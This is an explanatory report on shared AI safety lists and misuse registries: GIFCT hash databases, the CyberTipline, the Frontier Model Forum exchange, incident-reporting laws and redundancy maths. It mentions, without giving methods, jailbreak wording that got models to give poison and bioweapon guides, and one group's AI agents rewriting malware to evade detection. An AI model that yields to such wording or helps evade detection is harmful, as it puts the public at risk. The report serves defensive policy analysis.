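# Single points of failure in shared AI safety lists and misuse registries

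## What shared safety lists are and when one becomes a single point of failure

Shared safety lists are collections of known threats that one organisation maintains and many others check against. They can contain fingerprints of illegal images, accounts that criminals have used, or requests that an AI model should refuse. A small AI company, for example, may compare every image its users upload with another organisation's list of known child sexual abuse images. If that list's server stops responding, the company must either accept uploads it cannot check or accept none.

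Engineers call letting everything through *failing open* and blocking everything *failing closed*. A large platform might avoid the choice by falling back on its own list. The small company has no list of its own, and neither do the other small companies that made the same arrangement, so one fault removes the protection of all of them. The list is then a *single point of failure*, a component whose failure stops or corrupts every system that depends on it because nothing else can replace it in time.

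Three kinds of resource can become a single point of failure. A *shared blocklist* is a list of items, such as content fingerprints, web addresses or accounts, that several organisations use to decide what to block or review. For images and video, the entries are usually *hashes*, short digital fingerprints that let a company recognise a file without anyone sending it a copy. A *misuse registry* is a channel or database in which organisations record attempts to use AI systems for harm, so that others can act on them. An entry might describe an account, or a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. A *shared refusal list* is a common set of prompts, topics or rules that several developers use to decide what their models should refuse. A bad blocklist entry usually blocks one file or one website, while a bad registry entry can cause someone to lose their account at several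 companies. A bad refusal rule can make every model that follows it refuse a whole subject for all of its users.

A shared resource has an *operator* that runs it, *contributors* that add entries, and *subscribers* that rely on it. One organisation can fill all three roles. A big platform may contribute thousands of entries and use everyone else's, while a start-up will probably only subscribe, so it depends heavily on the resource but has little influence over how it is run.

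### Why organisations pool what they know

Attackers use AI products from more than one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists the use of several models as a trend its investigators were seeing, and Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes some of the cases. A cluster of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing automation they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. A Russia-based influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be meant for another company's video generator. Anthropic also flagged an actor that OpenAI had already disrupted, but OpenAI publicly confirmed the match only after Anthropic had published its report. A few months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) added the case of a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model.

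Each company therefore sees only part of what a user is doing. A request to polish the wording of an email looks like office work unless someone can connect it to a request for malware on another service. Banning the account isn't enough either. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) points out that a banned user can move to another developer's model, or spread the work over several models from the start to avoid detection. The paper proposes central reporting that alerts other developers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) finds the same gap among defenders, where a failure or attack that one organisation discovers often stays unknown to the rest until it happens again.

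Publishing case studies helps, but slowly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out on September 10 and covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A developer that relied on the public report alone could have learned of a case about nine months late. Anthropic also shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate, so a developer that was one of those partners could have had months more warning.

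Small firms also have reason to pool because they mostly cannot build such lists themselves. They see too few attacks to learn the patterns and have few people to investigate the ones they do see. Gekker and colleagues note that even where a technical fix exists, cost and limited capacity can delay or prevent its adoption. For child abuse images, the law adds another obstacle, since a company would need to hold the images to fingerprint them, and possession is a crime in many countries. Subscribing to a list that an authorised body maintains is therefore close to the only option.

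### Five ways a shared resource can fail its subscribers

An *outage* is the simplest failure. A power cut, an expired security certificate or a faulty software update makes the service unreachable, and it usually comes back after a few hours.

*Withdrawal* occurs when a service's operator, funder or members, or a government, decide to end the service or someone's access to it. Google, for example, decided to close Perspective API, a free service that scores online comments for toxicity. Subscribers may get months of notice, which an outage never gives them, but waiting will not restore the service.

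*Capture* means that a party gains control of the resource and uses it for its own ends instead of the agreed purpose, while the service keeps running. A government could add opposition videos to a list meant for terrorist propaganda, or a dominant member could shape the rules to suit its own products.

*Corrupted entries* are entries that are wrong, either by mistake or because someone planted them. A false entry makes subscribers block something harmless, while deleting or altering a correct one lets harmful material through. If subscribers act on matches without human review, they all repeat the error once their copies update.

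*Exclusion* is the failure to admit organisations that need access. The list works and its entries are sound, but a developer cannot meet the membership criteria, pay the fee, accept the legal terms or join from its country. Unlike a subscriber that loses protection through withdrawal, an excluded developer never had it and may not know what it is missing.

A subscriber can notice an outage or a withdrawal without help because its checks return errors. Capture and corruption are harder to catch because the checks return answers that look normal but are wrong. The subscriber therefore never faces the choice between failing open and failing closed. A company with a careful plan for downtime could still have no defence against bad entries in a list that stays online.

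### The test for a single point of failure

Whether a resource is a single point of failure depends on how many organisations rely on it, how fast they could replace it, and whether the replacement shares its sources, funder or jurisdiction.

The more companies rely on a list, the more damage its failure can do. If two hundred companies use the same list, an attacker who knows about the failure can target any of them, rather than just one.

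How quickly a list must be replaced depends on how long a subscriber can go without it. A service that screens uploads as they arrive can wait minutes, while a team that reads threat reports once a week can wait days. Finding another list takes less time than the remaining steps, which are negotiating terms, passing the new operator's vetting, connecting the software and checking that the new list catches roughly what the old one did.

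Overlap between the resource and its substitute is the easiest part to miss, since two services with different names and websites look separate. Reliability engineers have studied this problem for decades as *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several supposedly independent components at once. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, separates the root cause, which explains why a component failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several failed together. He says that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. For safety lists, one would add a hotline that supplies entries to both services, a foundation that funds both and a government that can order both to stop.

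The similarity that matters changes with the kind of failure:

| Failure | A substitute gives little protection if it shares |
|---|---|
| Outage | hosting, software or network supplier |
| Withdrawal | funder, or a government with power over both |
| Capture | owner, controlling members or jurisdiction |
| Corrupted entries | contributors, or an automatic feed from the original |
| Exclusion | membership criteria or legal terms |

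A nightly copy of a list on another company's servers protects well against an outage but does almost nothing against corrupted entries, because it copies those too.

If two hundred firms use the list that the small company in the opening example relies on, the only other operator needs six weeks to vet a new member, and both operators get most of their entries from one hotline, then the list meets every criterion for a single point of failure. The same outage would be only a nuisance to a large platform that subscribes to the list but keeps last night's copy and runs its own detection. A list can therefore be a single point of failure for one subscriber but not for another, depending on how each relies on it.

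### What a second service buys

Using two overlapping blocklist services can greatly reduce the time a subscriber goes without coverage. Suppose one service is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and the subscriber adds a second that is just as reliable. If the two fail independently, both are down 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of the time, which is about 53 minutes a year.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Apostolakis (2007), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, warns that engineers cannot in general make it even for two identical parts in one machine, where the chance of a double failure is at least the product of the separate chances and may be well above it. The usual correction is the beta-factor model. It splits failures into a share β that hits both units together and a remaining share 1 − β that hits one unit alone. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in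 *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, trace it to the nuclear industry in 1974. If p is the fraction of time each service is down, and shared failures last about as long as the others, then approximately

P(both down) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp is the fraction of time that shared causes take down both services. The squared term is the fraction of time that two separate faults coincide. With p = 1% and β = 10%, the shared part is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and the coincidence part is (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081. Together they come to about 0.11%, or nine and a half hours a year. The second service cuts downtime roughly ninefold rather than a hundredfold, and shared causes account for more than 90% of what remains.

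| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both services down | Hours a year | Improvement over one service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.9 | 100 times |
| 1% | 0.02% | 1.7 | 50 times |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9.5 | 9 times |
| 50% | 0.50% | 44 | 2 times |
| 100% | 1.00% | 88 | none |

These numbers are illustrative. The 1% is an assumption, and the 10% comes from hardware, where common causes typically account for one tenth of all failures, according to Jones (2025) in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*. Apostolakis reports a measured β of 13% from 474 reports of in-flight anomalies on the Space Shuttle orbiter, while Rausand cites a checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 that recommends values between 1% and 10% for sensors. None of these figures describes safety lists. Two lists that draw on the same few contributors could plausibly have a much higher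 β than two valves, at least for corrupted entries.

With the same assumptions, adding a third service reduces total downtime only from 9.5 hours a year to 8.8, because extra services cannot reduce it below βp. Lowering β from 10% to 1% with only two services would save nearly eight hours. Jones reaches the same conclusion for spacecraft and recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, with no shared control, power or location. A subscriber that can afford only one improvement should usually make its existing backup more different from its main service before buying another.

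The model assumes that a common cause disables every unit at once. This is harmless with two services but makes larger groups look less reliable than they are, as Govardhan Rao and colleagues note. The model also measures downtime, so it fits outages best. Two lists on separate servers with one funder might have a β near zero for outages and near one for withdrawal. Averaging those into a single figure would hide what a subscriber most needs to know, which is that if one list is withdrawn, the other probably will be too.

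### What exists for AI today

Shared blocklists are in daily use. The main ones are hash databases of known abuse and terrorist material. Online platforms set them up before generative AI, and AI companies can apply them to uploads and to their models' outputs. They cover only files that someone has already found and hashed, so a newly generated image will normally have no entry.

Misuse registries are only partly built. Six large developers are piloting an exchange through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls the exchange's scope deliberately narrow. Gekker and colleagues support a dedicated AI centre like those serving finance and energy, but it is still a proposal. US law already requires online services to report the child sexual abuse material they detect to the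 National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and de Mello Barreto treats this as a possible model for AI misuse more broadly. No public, industry-wide register of banned AI users appears to exist.

The same goes for a shared refusal list. Developers write their own rules about what their models refuse. The closest thing to a common list is a safety classifier (a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless) that one company publishes and others build into their products.

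Much of the evidence about failure therefore has to come from older shared systems in content moderation and computer security. These systems are a good guide to problems with outages, funding and control, because a server, budget or board can fail in the same way whatever the entries describe. They are a weaker guide to the entries themselves. The hash of an illegal image stays valid for years, but Gekker and colleagues expect that a vulnerability found in an AI system today may be irrelevant within months. An old copy of a misuse registry may therefore be close to useless in an emergency, even though a hash list of the same age would still be a decent substitute.

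## How AI companies share reports of misuse

When an AI company bans someone for misusing its model, it usually tells no one else. OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that most of its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, stay between the company and the user. Police, regulators and other developers hear of a case only if the company chooses to tell them or a law requires it to. Each receives reports through a different channel, with its own operator and rules. The case of a user who asks a chatbot for help making a poison shows where these reports go.

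### From detection to a ban

Automated systems usually flag a request first. OpenAI's include classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists. Software often can't tell whether a question comes from a crime novelist or a poisoner, so a trained reviewer then reads the request alongside the rest of the conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, send the case for closer review or decide that the user broke the rules. If the offence warrants a ban, OpenAI closes the account, bans any others the user has and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

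Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar sequence, but adds that investigators try to identify who is behind the activity and use what they learn to improve the company's classifiers and policies. Some leads come from outside partners, so one company's tip can start another's investigation. Anthropic shares information as the last step, and only "when relevant".

A company that bans a user may know the person's email address or payment details, as well as the method they used, such as the wording that got past the model's safeguards. Account details would help another developer recognise the same person, while the wording would help it recognise anyone who tries the same method, and sharing the wording does much less harm if the ban was a mistake. A channel that carries only methods is therefore easier to set up, but it doesn't stop a banned user from starting again elsewhere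 with a new one.

### Whether to tell the police

OpenAI investigates further when a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, and it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company says its criteria are flexible because a user may be planning violence without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date.

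Serious cases have fallen below that threshold. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account flagged by its misuse-detection systems but did not refer the user to the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Canadian police allege that the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026.

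The poison case closely resembles a real one. On July 25, 2026 (CybersecAsia, *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*, 2026), the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into how AI companies handle questions about biological weapons and poisons. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had banned accounts linked to such questions without notifying law enforcement (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*). Pearl (2026) reports that the users numbered in the hundreds worldwide (*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

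OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could harm people, and that it reports conversations to law enforcement when it identifies an imminent and credible risk. It also told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons.

The reply matches the company's published policy, but the policy seems to fit a planned shooting better than a biological weapon. Someone collecting instructions for a weapon may be months from being able to use it, so the risk could be credible and very large without being imminent. But many of the hundreds of users were probably curious, studying or writing fiction, and a lower threshold would have sent police to some of them. IBTimes UK notes that AI companies argue discretion lets them deal with threats without disrupting legitimate research. The public accounts don't say how many users OpenAI's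 own reviewers considered dangerous, so it is hard to judge whether the company missed a few obvious referrals or made hundreds of reasonable decisions.

US law did not require a report. Chinese law is stricter, at least as written. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, noted in November 2025 that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba to report users' misuse to the authorities. But those rules mainly concern unlawful content, and the institute does not treat them as a system for catastrophic risks.

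Even a police report would not have warned other AI companies, although the Journal found that users had asked Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok similar questions.

### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum separates three activities that people often treat as one:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
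|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, often before any harm | After an event that meets a set definition | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who tells whom | Companies, researchers and governments tell each other | A company tells an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
| Basis | Usually voluntary | Usually a law or an order | The company's own plans, sometimes with outside help |

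If OpenAI sent the poison user's wording to Anthropic, that would be information sharing. A legally required notice to a regulator would be incident reporting, and an urgent fix to stop the wording from working again would be part of incident response.

The Forum warns against imposing a duty to report on companies because they join a sharing group, since they would then limit what they tell each other. It also notes that a duty to report doesn't give the recipient the staff or skills to act. A company that loses one channel therefore can't easily replace it with another. For example, a regulator that receives incident reports has no routine way to pass a new jailbreak (a wording that tricks a model into answering a request it should refuse) to the reporting company's competitors by the next morning.

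### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The main channel between AI developers grew out of promises companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these promises, which was to share information about safety risks and attempts to get around safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to build a secure way to share this information. It started small, by arranging for researchers at other member firms to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's threat reports.

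All of its members then signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, restricted the exchange to member firms and said that working out its scope and legal protections had taken about a year. The six companies in the pilot are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information in three categories:

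- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about possible attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

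The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses: threat detection and security, safe model development, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, safety guidance, monitoring systems, and vulnerability assessments. A company can, for example, use a competitor's jailbreak report to create examples that train its own model to refuse. Without these limits, a company might fear that a report about its model's weaknesses would help a rival's sales team, and antitrust authorities might object to competitors exchanging technical details in private.

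The Frontier Model Forum has published two updates on results. The first, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026), reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also said the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for *dual-use prompts*, which are requests in biology or cybersecurity that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The second, in May, said the exchange had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms.

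These results are encouraging, but the Forum has not said how many items members shared, how quickly they shared them or which attacks this stopped. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in the White House commitments, which included no way to check whether companies had kept them. The exchange clearly carries useful material, but outsiders can't tell whether losing it would set members back by a day or by months.

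### Does the exchange carry account identities?

The Forum's public documents do not make clear whether the shared information includes identities. Some of the language suggests that it does, since threat information can cover "potential threat actors" and one permitted use is "threat actor profiling". The phrase "cyber-threat indicators" usually refers to data such as internet addresses and malicious domains, which can help to trace a person.

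But none of the documents mentions account names, email addresses or payment details. And the definition of a threat is about attacks on the models themselves. A user who tricks ChatGPT into giving poison instructions has arguably manipulated a model, while one who asks and gets an answer probably hasn't. Members may well share details of known hacking groups but not of ordinary banned users, though this is a guess.

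In the poison case, Anthropic could plausibly learn from OpenAI how the user got past the safeguards, but there is no public evidence that it would learn who the user was. xAI is not a member and might learn neither. The Future of Life Institute found no visible evidence that xAI systematically shares incident data with other companies.

### Who runs the exchange and where it is going

The Frontier Model Forum is small for the job it does. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue at $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. The Forum describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit, and all six board members it lists are executives of the six member companies. To join, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety and intends to contribute. The small AI companies that most need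 help detecting misuse would fail the first requirement.

The Forum has some experience of taking over a programme when its operator closes. The Meridian Institute used to manage the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme supported by the Forum's founding members and several philanthropies. When the institute announced in June 2025 that it would wind down, the Forum began managing the fund itself. No public document names an organisation that would take over the exchange if its operator closed.

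The Forum now wants to pilot sharing with other frontier AI companies, explore sharing with governments, and develop, host and distribute safety tools, including some too sensitive to publish. Wider membership would help the companies that are left out, but hosting could create a new dependency. A member that receives a jailbreak report can save it and keep using it if the Forum's servers go down. But if members' products called a Forum-hosted tool on every user request, an outage would leave those products without that safety check. The Forum has not said whether it plans to host such tools.

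### The CyberTipline

If the user had uploaded a child sexual abuse image to an AI image generator instead of asking about poison, the company would have had to report it. Such reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. The U.S. REPORT Act of 2024 strengthened the legal duty to report and extended it to online enticement and child sex trafficking.

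The U.S. Code's current *Reporting requirements of providers* requires a company to report the material as soon as reasonably possible once it has "actual knowledge" of it. The law does not require companies to monitor users or search for material, so a company that never looks may have little to report. A service with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that, with lower limits for smaller services. The company must keep the contents of its report for a year.

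NCMEC makes every report available to law enforcement, including agencies abroad. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year. Staff escalated more than 53,000 of them as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. About 77% of the 21.3 million concerned users outside the United States, and NCMEC's partners in 170 countries and territories receive reports.

Unlike de Mello Barreto's proposed central system, the CyberTipline could not alert other developers to a banned user. A company that files a report can disclose the information in it only to law enforcement or NCMEC, or in response to legal process. NCMEC can pass information to other companies only under a separate provision, which covers technical identifiers such as hashes. A misuse registry built on the same model would therefore need different disclosure rules.

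Reports vary in quality because the law leaves most of their contents to the company's discretion. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, for example, the CyberTipline received 1.5 million reports connected to generative AI in 2025. Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million of them after detecting suspected abuse material in AI training data, and these reports contained no actionable information. About 182,000 reports involved people who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made abuse material.

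The reporting form that everyone uses made this harder to spot. It had a single box marked "Generative AI", which Amazon ticked 380,000 times in the first half of 2025. A researcher writing for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society complained that for six months nobody outside Amazon, and perhaps NCMEC, knew what those ticks meant. The ambiguous box distorted the picture for everyone who relied on the totals, including academics. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 440,000 reports of "AI-generated material" for the same six months. If that total includes Amazon's reports, as it almost certainly does, more than four fifths of it was about training data.

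NCMEC also depends heavily on a few organisations. More than 2,000 online services have registered with it, but five companies sent more than 75% of the reports it received from such services in 2025. The Justice Department supports its CyberTipline. Amazon has a seat on NCMEC's board, gives it money and provides millions of dollars in cloud credits for its critical infrastructure. A serious failure at Amazon's cloud business could disrupt NCMEC and many of the services that report to it at the same time.

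### Incident reports to governments

Laws in the EU and California require AI developers to report certain incidents, but these laws focus on harm and on models that behave dangerously, and were not written to track individual users.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code calls for an initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. The company must also explain the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. A serious incident generally means actual harm, such as a death or major disruption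 to critical infrastructure, so a request about poison that led only to a ban would probably not count.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers events such as catastrophic harm or an injury caused by losing control of a model, so it probably wouldn't cover the poison request either.

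The case for this kind of reporting is that safety testing can't catch everything. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments need to learn about harms that appear once people are using a model, and that existing regulators could act on many of them. Incident reports are therefore useful for changing rules or investigating a company, but much less useful to another developer that wants to know about a current attack.

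The US government has also set up a group in which AI developers and essential services share information, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. The group deals with software vulnerabilities that AI systems discover, so it doesn't fill the gap in sharing misuse reports.

### Published threat reports and incident databases

Company threat reports are the easiest channel to use because anyone can read them. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). The company chose the most notable and novel cases, so a routine poison request is unlikely to appear.

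Published cases can be very detailed. Anthropic published one operator's online handle and the malware names for a group it calls GTG-20006, which it links to Russian state espionage. Other companies can search their own records for the handle and malware names. But the group's AI agents rewrote its malware whenever a security product detected it, so a list of known files could be out of date before another company loads the list. The description of how the group works will probably stay useful longer.

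Anthropic has also published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. Staff summarized each account's activity. The analysis resembles a misuse registry more closely than case studies do, but it comes from one company and covers one kind of misuse.

Companies publish misuse reports voluntarily, and some publish much more than others. By the Future of Life Institute's count, OpenAI issued eight reports between February 2024 and October 2025. Google published a study of attempts to misuse Gemini. The institute found no such reports about Meta's frontier models, and xAI had not said whether it would publish any.

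Public incident databases mostly collect what journalists have already reported. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one. Its entry on the Journal's investigation, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), appeared a day after the newspaper's story. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers in a disclaimer not to present it as the organisation's official view. The entry makes the case easy to find, but a developer can't use it to recognise a user or block a jailbreak.

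### What would be lost without each channel

| Channel | Operator and main funder | Compulsory? | Who can read the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum exchange | The Forum, with industry money | No | Member companies |
| CyberTipline | NCMEC, with support from the Justice Department, companies and others | Yes, once a company knows of the material | NCMEC and law enforcement |
| EU incident reports | European Commission and national authorities, with public money | Yes, for the most capable models | Regulators |
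| California incident reports | State Office of Emergency Services, with public money | Yes, for frontier developers | State officials |
| Company threat reports | Each company | No | Anyone |
| OECD incident monitor | The OECD, mainly with member governments' money | No | Anyone |

The CyberTipline would be the hardest to replace. Other hotlines, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, have the expertise to process abuse reports, but US law directs companies to the CyberTipline or a successor "operated by NCMEC". If NCMEC closed, companies would still be legally required to report to it until Congress changed the law. They could contact the police directly, but each force would have to sort through reports that NCMEC now checks for duplicates, prioritises and sends to the right country.

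Direct contact between companies, which Anthropic already uses, could partly replace the Forum's exchange. But six companies form 15 pairs, and each pair might need its own legal terms for sharing sensitive material. Without the exchange, security teams would probably keep talking informally in an emergency, but they would lose the common rules on confidentiality and permitted use that make lawyers comfortable with sharing a whole collection of jailbreaks.

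EU and California reports partly overlap because the same large developers must file both. If one system ended, the other government would still learn of many of the same incidents, although it would have no general duty to share that information. Neither system would replace the exchange between companies or the CyberTipline.

Only the company that runs a model can see what its users do with it, so that company's threat reports have no real substitute. If Anthropic stopped publishing them, OpenAI's reports would continue but would describe different cases.

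An incident database is much easier to replace. The AI Incident Database, which a separate non-profit runs, also relies largely on news coverage, so it would catch many of the same stories if the OECD's monitor closed. It would not help if the news coverage stopped. The Journal relied partly on current and former employees of AI companies, and without them both databases might have missed OpenAI's bans.

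## How shared blocklists of known harmful content work

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that began in 2017 with four technology companies as members, runs a shared blocklist of terrorist images, videos and documents. NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation run lists for child sexual abuse material, under much stricter laws. All three lists consist of hashes.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

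A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file, and the same file always produces the same string. The kind of hash determines how the string changes when someone edits the file.

Cryptographic hashes recognise only exact copies. MD5, an old algorithm still in use, turns "hello" into a string that begins 5d41402a and "Hello" into one that begins 8b1a9953. Changing one letter alters the whole string, and so does saving a video again at slightly lower quality. Thorley (2023), then GIFCT's director of technology, explains in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* that these hashes are quick to compute and very precise but miss every altered copy.

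Perceptual hashes give similar pictures similar strings. PDQ, an algorithm that Meta released for still images, shrinks a picture to a small grey grid and measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark. It writes a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for the rest. Resizing the picture barely affects these patterns, so only a few digits change. To compare two hashes *a* and *b*, software counts the positions where they differ, *d*(*a*, *b*), and reports a match if

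*d*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *t*

where *t* is a threshold that the subscriber can adjust. Two unrelated pictures usually differ in about 128 of the 256 positions, and a common setting for *t* is 31. A higher threshold catches more heavily edited copies but also more innocent lookalikes. Two companies with the same list can therefore get different matches.

Other perceptual algorithms include PhotoDNA for images, TMK for videos and TLSH for the text of PDFs. They need more computing power and storage than cryptographic hashes, so GIFCT's database supports both kinds.

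GIFCT says nobody can rebuild the original from a hash. This is a safe assumption for a cryptographic hash of a video, but a perceptual hash is designed to keep a rough outline of the picture. Thorley mentioned signs in 2023 that AI systems could reverse some hashing algorithms.

### One video's route through GIFCT's database

Suppose a moderator at a file-hosting service finds an ISIS recruitment video. The moderator first checks it against GIFCT's *taxonomy*, the written rules for what members may add to the shared list. The rules are based on who made the content and what behaviour it shows or encourages. The video qualifies because ISIS is on the UN Security Council's sanctions list and the video is recruitment material.

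The taxonomy used to cover only groups on that list. GIFCT widened it in 2019 to include footage that attackers film or livestream, and later added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda. Under the rules in GIFCT's *Transparency Report 2022* (2022), a bystander's video of an attack doesn't qualify, however violent it is.

The hosting service computes the hashes, labels them "recruitment and instruction" and uploads them to the database. It does not upload the video or any information about the user who posted it.

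The next day, someone posts a compressed copy on a chat platform that also belongs to GIFCT. The platform's software hashes the upload, finds a close match in the database and sends the video to a human reviewer, who watches it and applies the platform's own rules. Under those rules, the reviewer may remove the video, ban the user, or leave the video up if it is part of a news report.

A new entry does not automatically remove anything from another member's platform. Members can use the labels to choose which hashes they match against. A company that bans all praise of terrorism might use most of the list, while another might use only the hashes labeled as graphic violence.

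Human review matters because a clip produces the same hash whether a recruiter or a journalist posts it. But GIFCT does not dictate how members use hashes, and some members have few people to review matches. *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a summary of a discussion held by the Global Network Initiative, a free-expression and privacy group, notes that small platforms have less capacity for review.

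### What the database contains

GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* counts about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, representing 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and about 200 texts. An item is a cluster of files that look the same or nearly the same to a person. Items have almost six hashes on average, partly because they include edited copies and possibly also because some files are hashed with several algorithms.

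Versions of harmful content can multiply quickly. After the Buffalo shooting in May 2022, members added 870 visually distinct items to GIFCT's database while its emergency procedure was active. By the end of 2025, the database held 46,280 hashes with the Buffalo label.

The number of hashes is therefore a poor measure of how much distinct material a list covers. GIFCT's database gained about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but GIFCT reported the same rounded total of 408,000 items as a year earlier. Either most of the new hashes were versions of items already in the database, or members removed about as many items as they added.

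About 92% of the hashes have a label for behaviour. Of these, 76% concern content that glorifies terrorist acts, 16% graphic violence, 6% recruitment and instruction, and 2% credible threats of an imminent attack. Around 13% of all hashes also have a label for a particular attack. Nearly 70% of those relate to two attacks, the killing of a man in Udaipur, India, in 2022 and the Christchurch mosque shootings in 2019.

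The original focus on the UN list probably still affects coverage. In 2022 only 0.05% of hashes had a label for ideology, but 97% of those concerned Islamist extremism. GIFCT attributed this skew to the database's early rules. A platform whose main problem is neo-Nazi propaganda might find only a small share of the entries useful.

### What feedback on 2% of hashes shows

Members can record whether they agree that a hash belongs in the database and has the right label. At the end of 2025, about 2% of hashes had such feedback, and most of it was positive. GIFCT's *2023 Annual Transparency Report* (2025) explains that the contributor's decision to add a hash is treated as the first response, so a hash needs at least two responses to count as having feedback. If GIFCT still counts this way, about 48,000 hashes have a recorded second response and more than 2.3 million have only the contributor's.

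More than 2% of entries may have had a second look, because a reviewer at another company may watch a matching video, agree that it breaks the rules and delete it without recording anything. GIFCT said in 2022 that members had not used the feedback tool extensively, and it has since looked into what discourages them. Some entries may also never have matched anything on another platform, so no other member has had a file to review.

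The feedback also does not provide a reliable estimate of how accurate the whole database is. In 2022, 6% of the hashes with feedback had a response saying that the content did not meet the taxonomy. GIFCT warned against applying that rate to the rest because members had not given feedback evenly across the database. Members may comment mostly when they have doubts, which would make the database look worse than it is, or mostly on famous videos that are easy to judge, which would make it look better.

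The rate of disagreement over the taxonomy fell to less than 0.01% in 2023. Such a steep fall in one year is hard to explain by improved accuracy alone. Members may have removed the disputed entries, or GIFCT may have changed how it calculated the rate.

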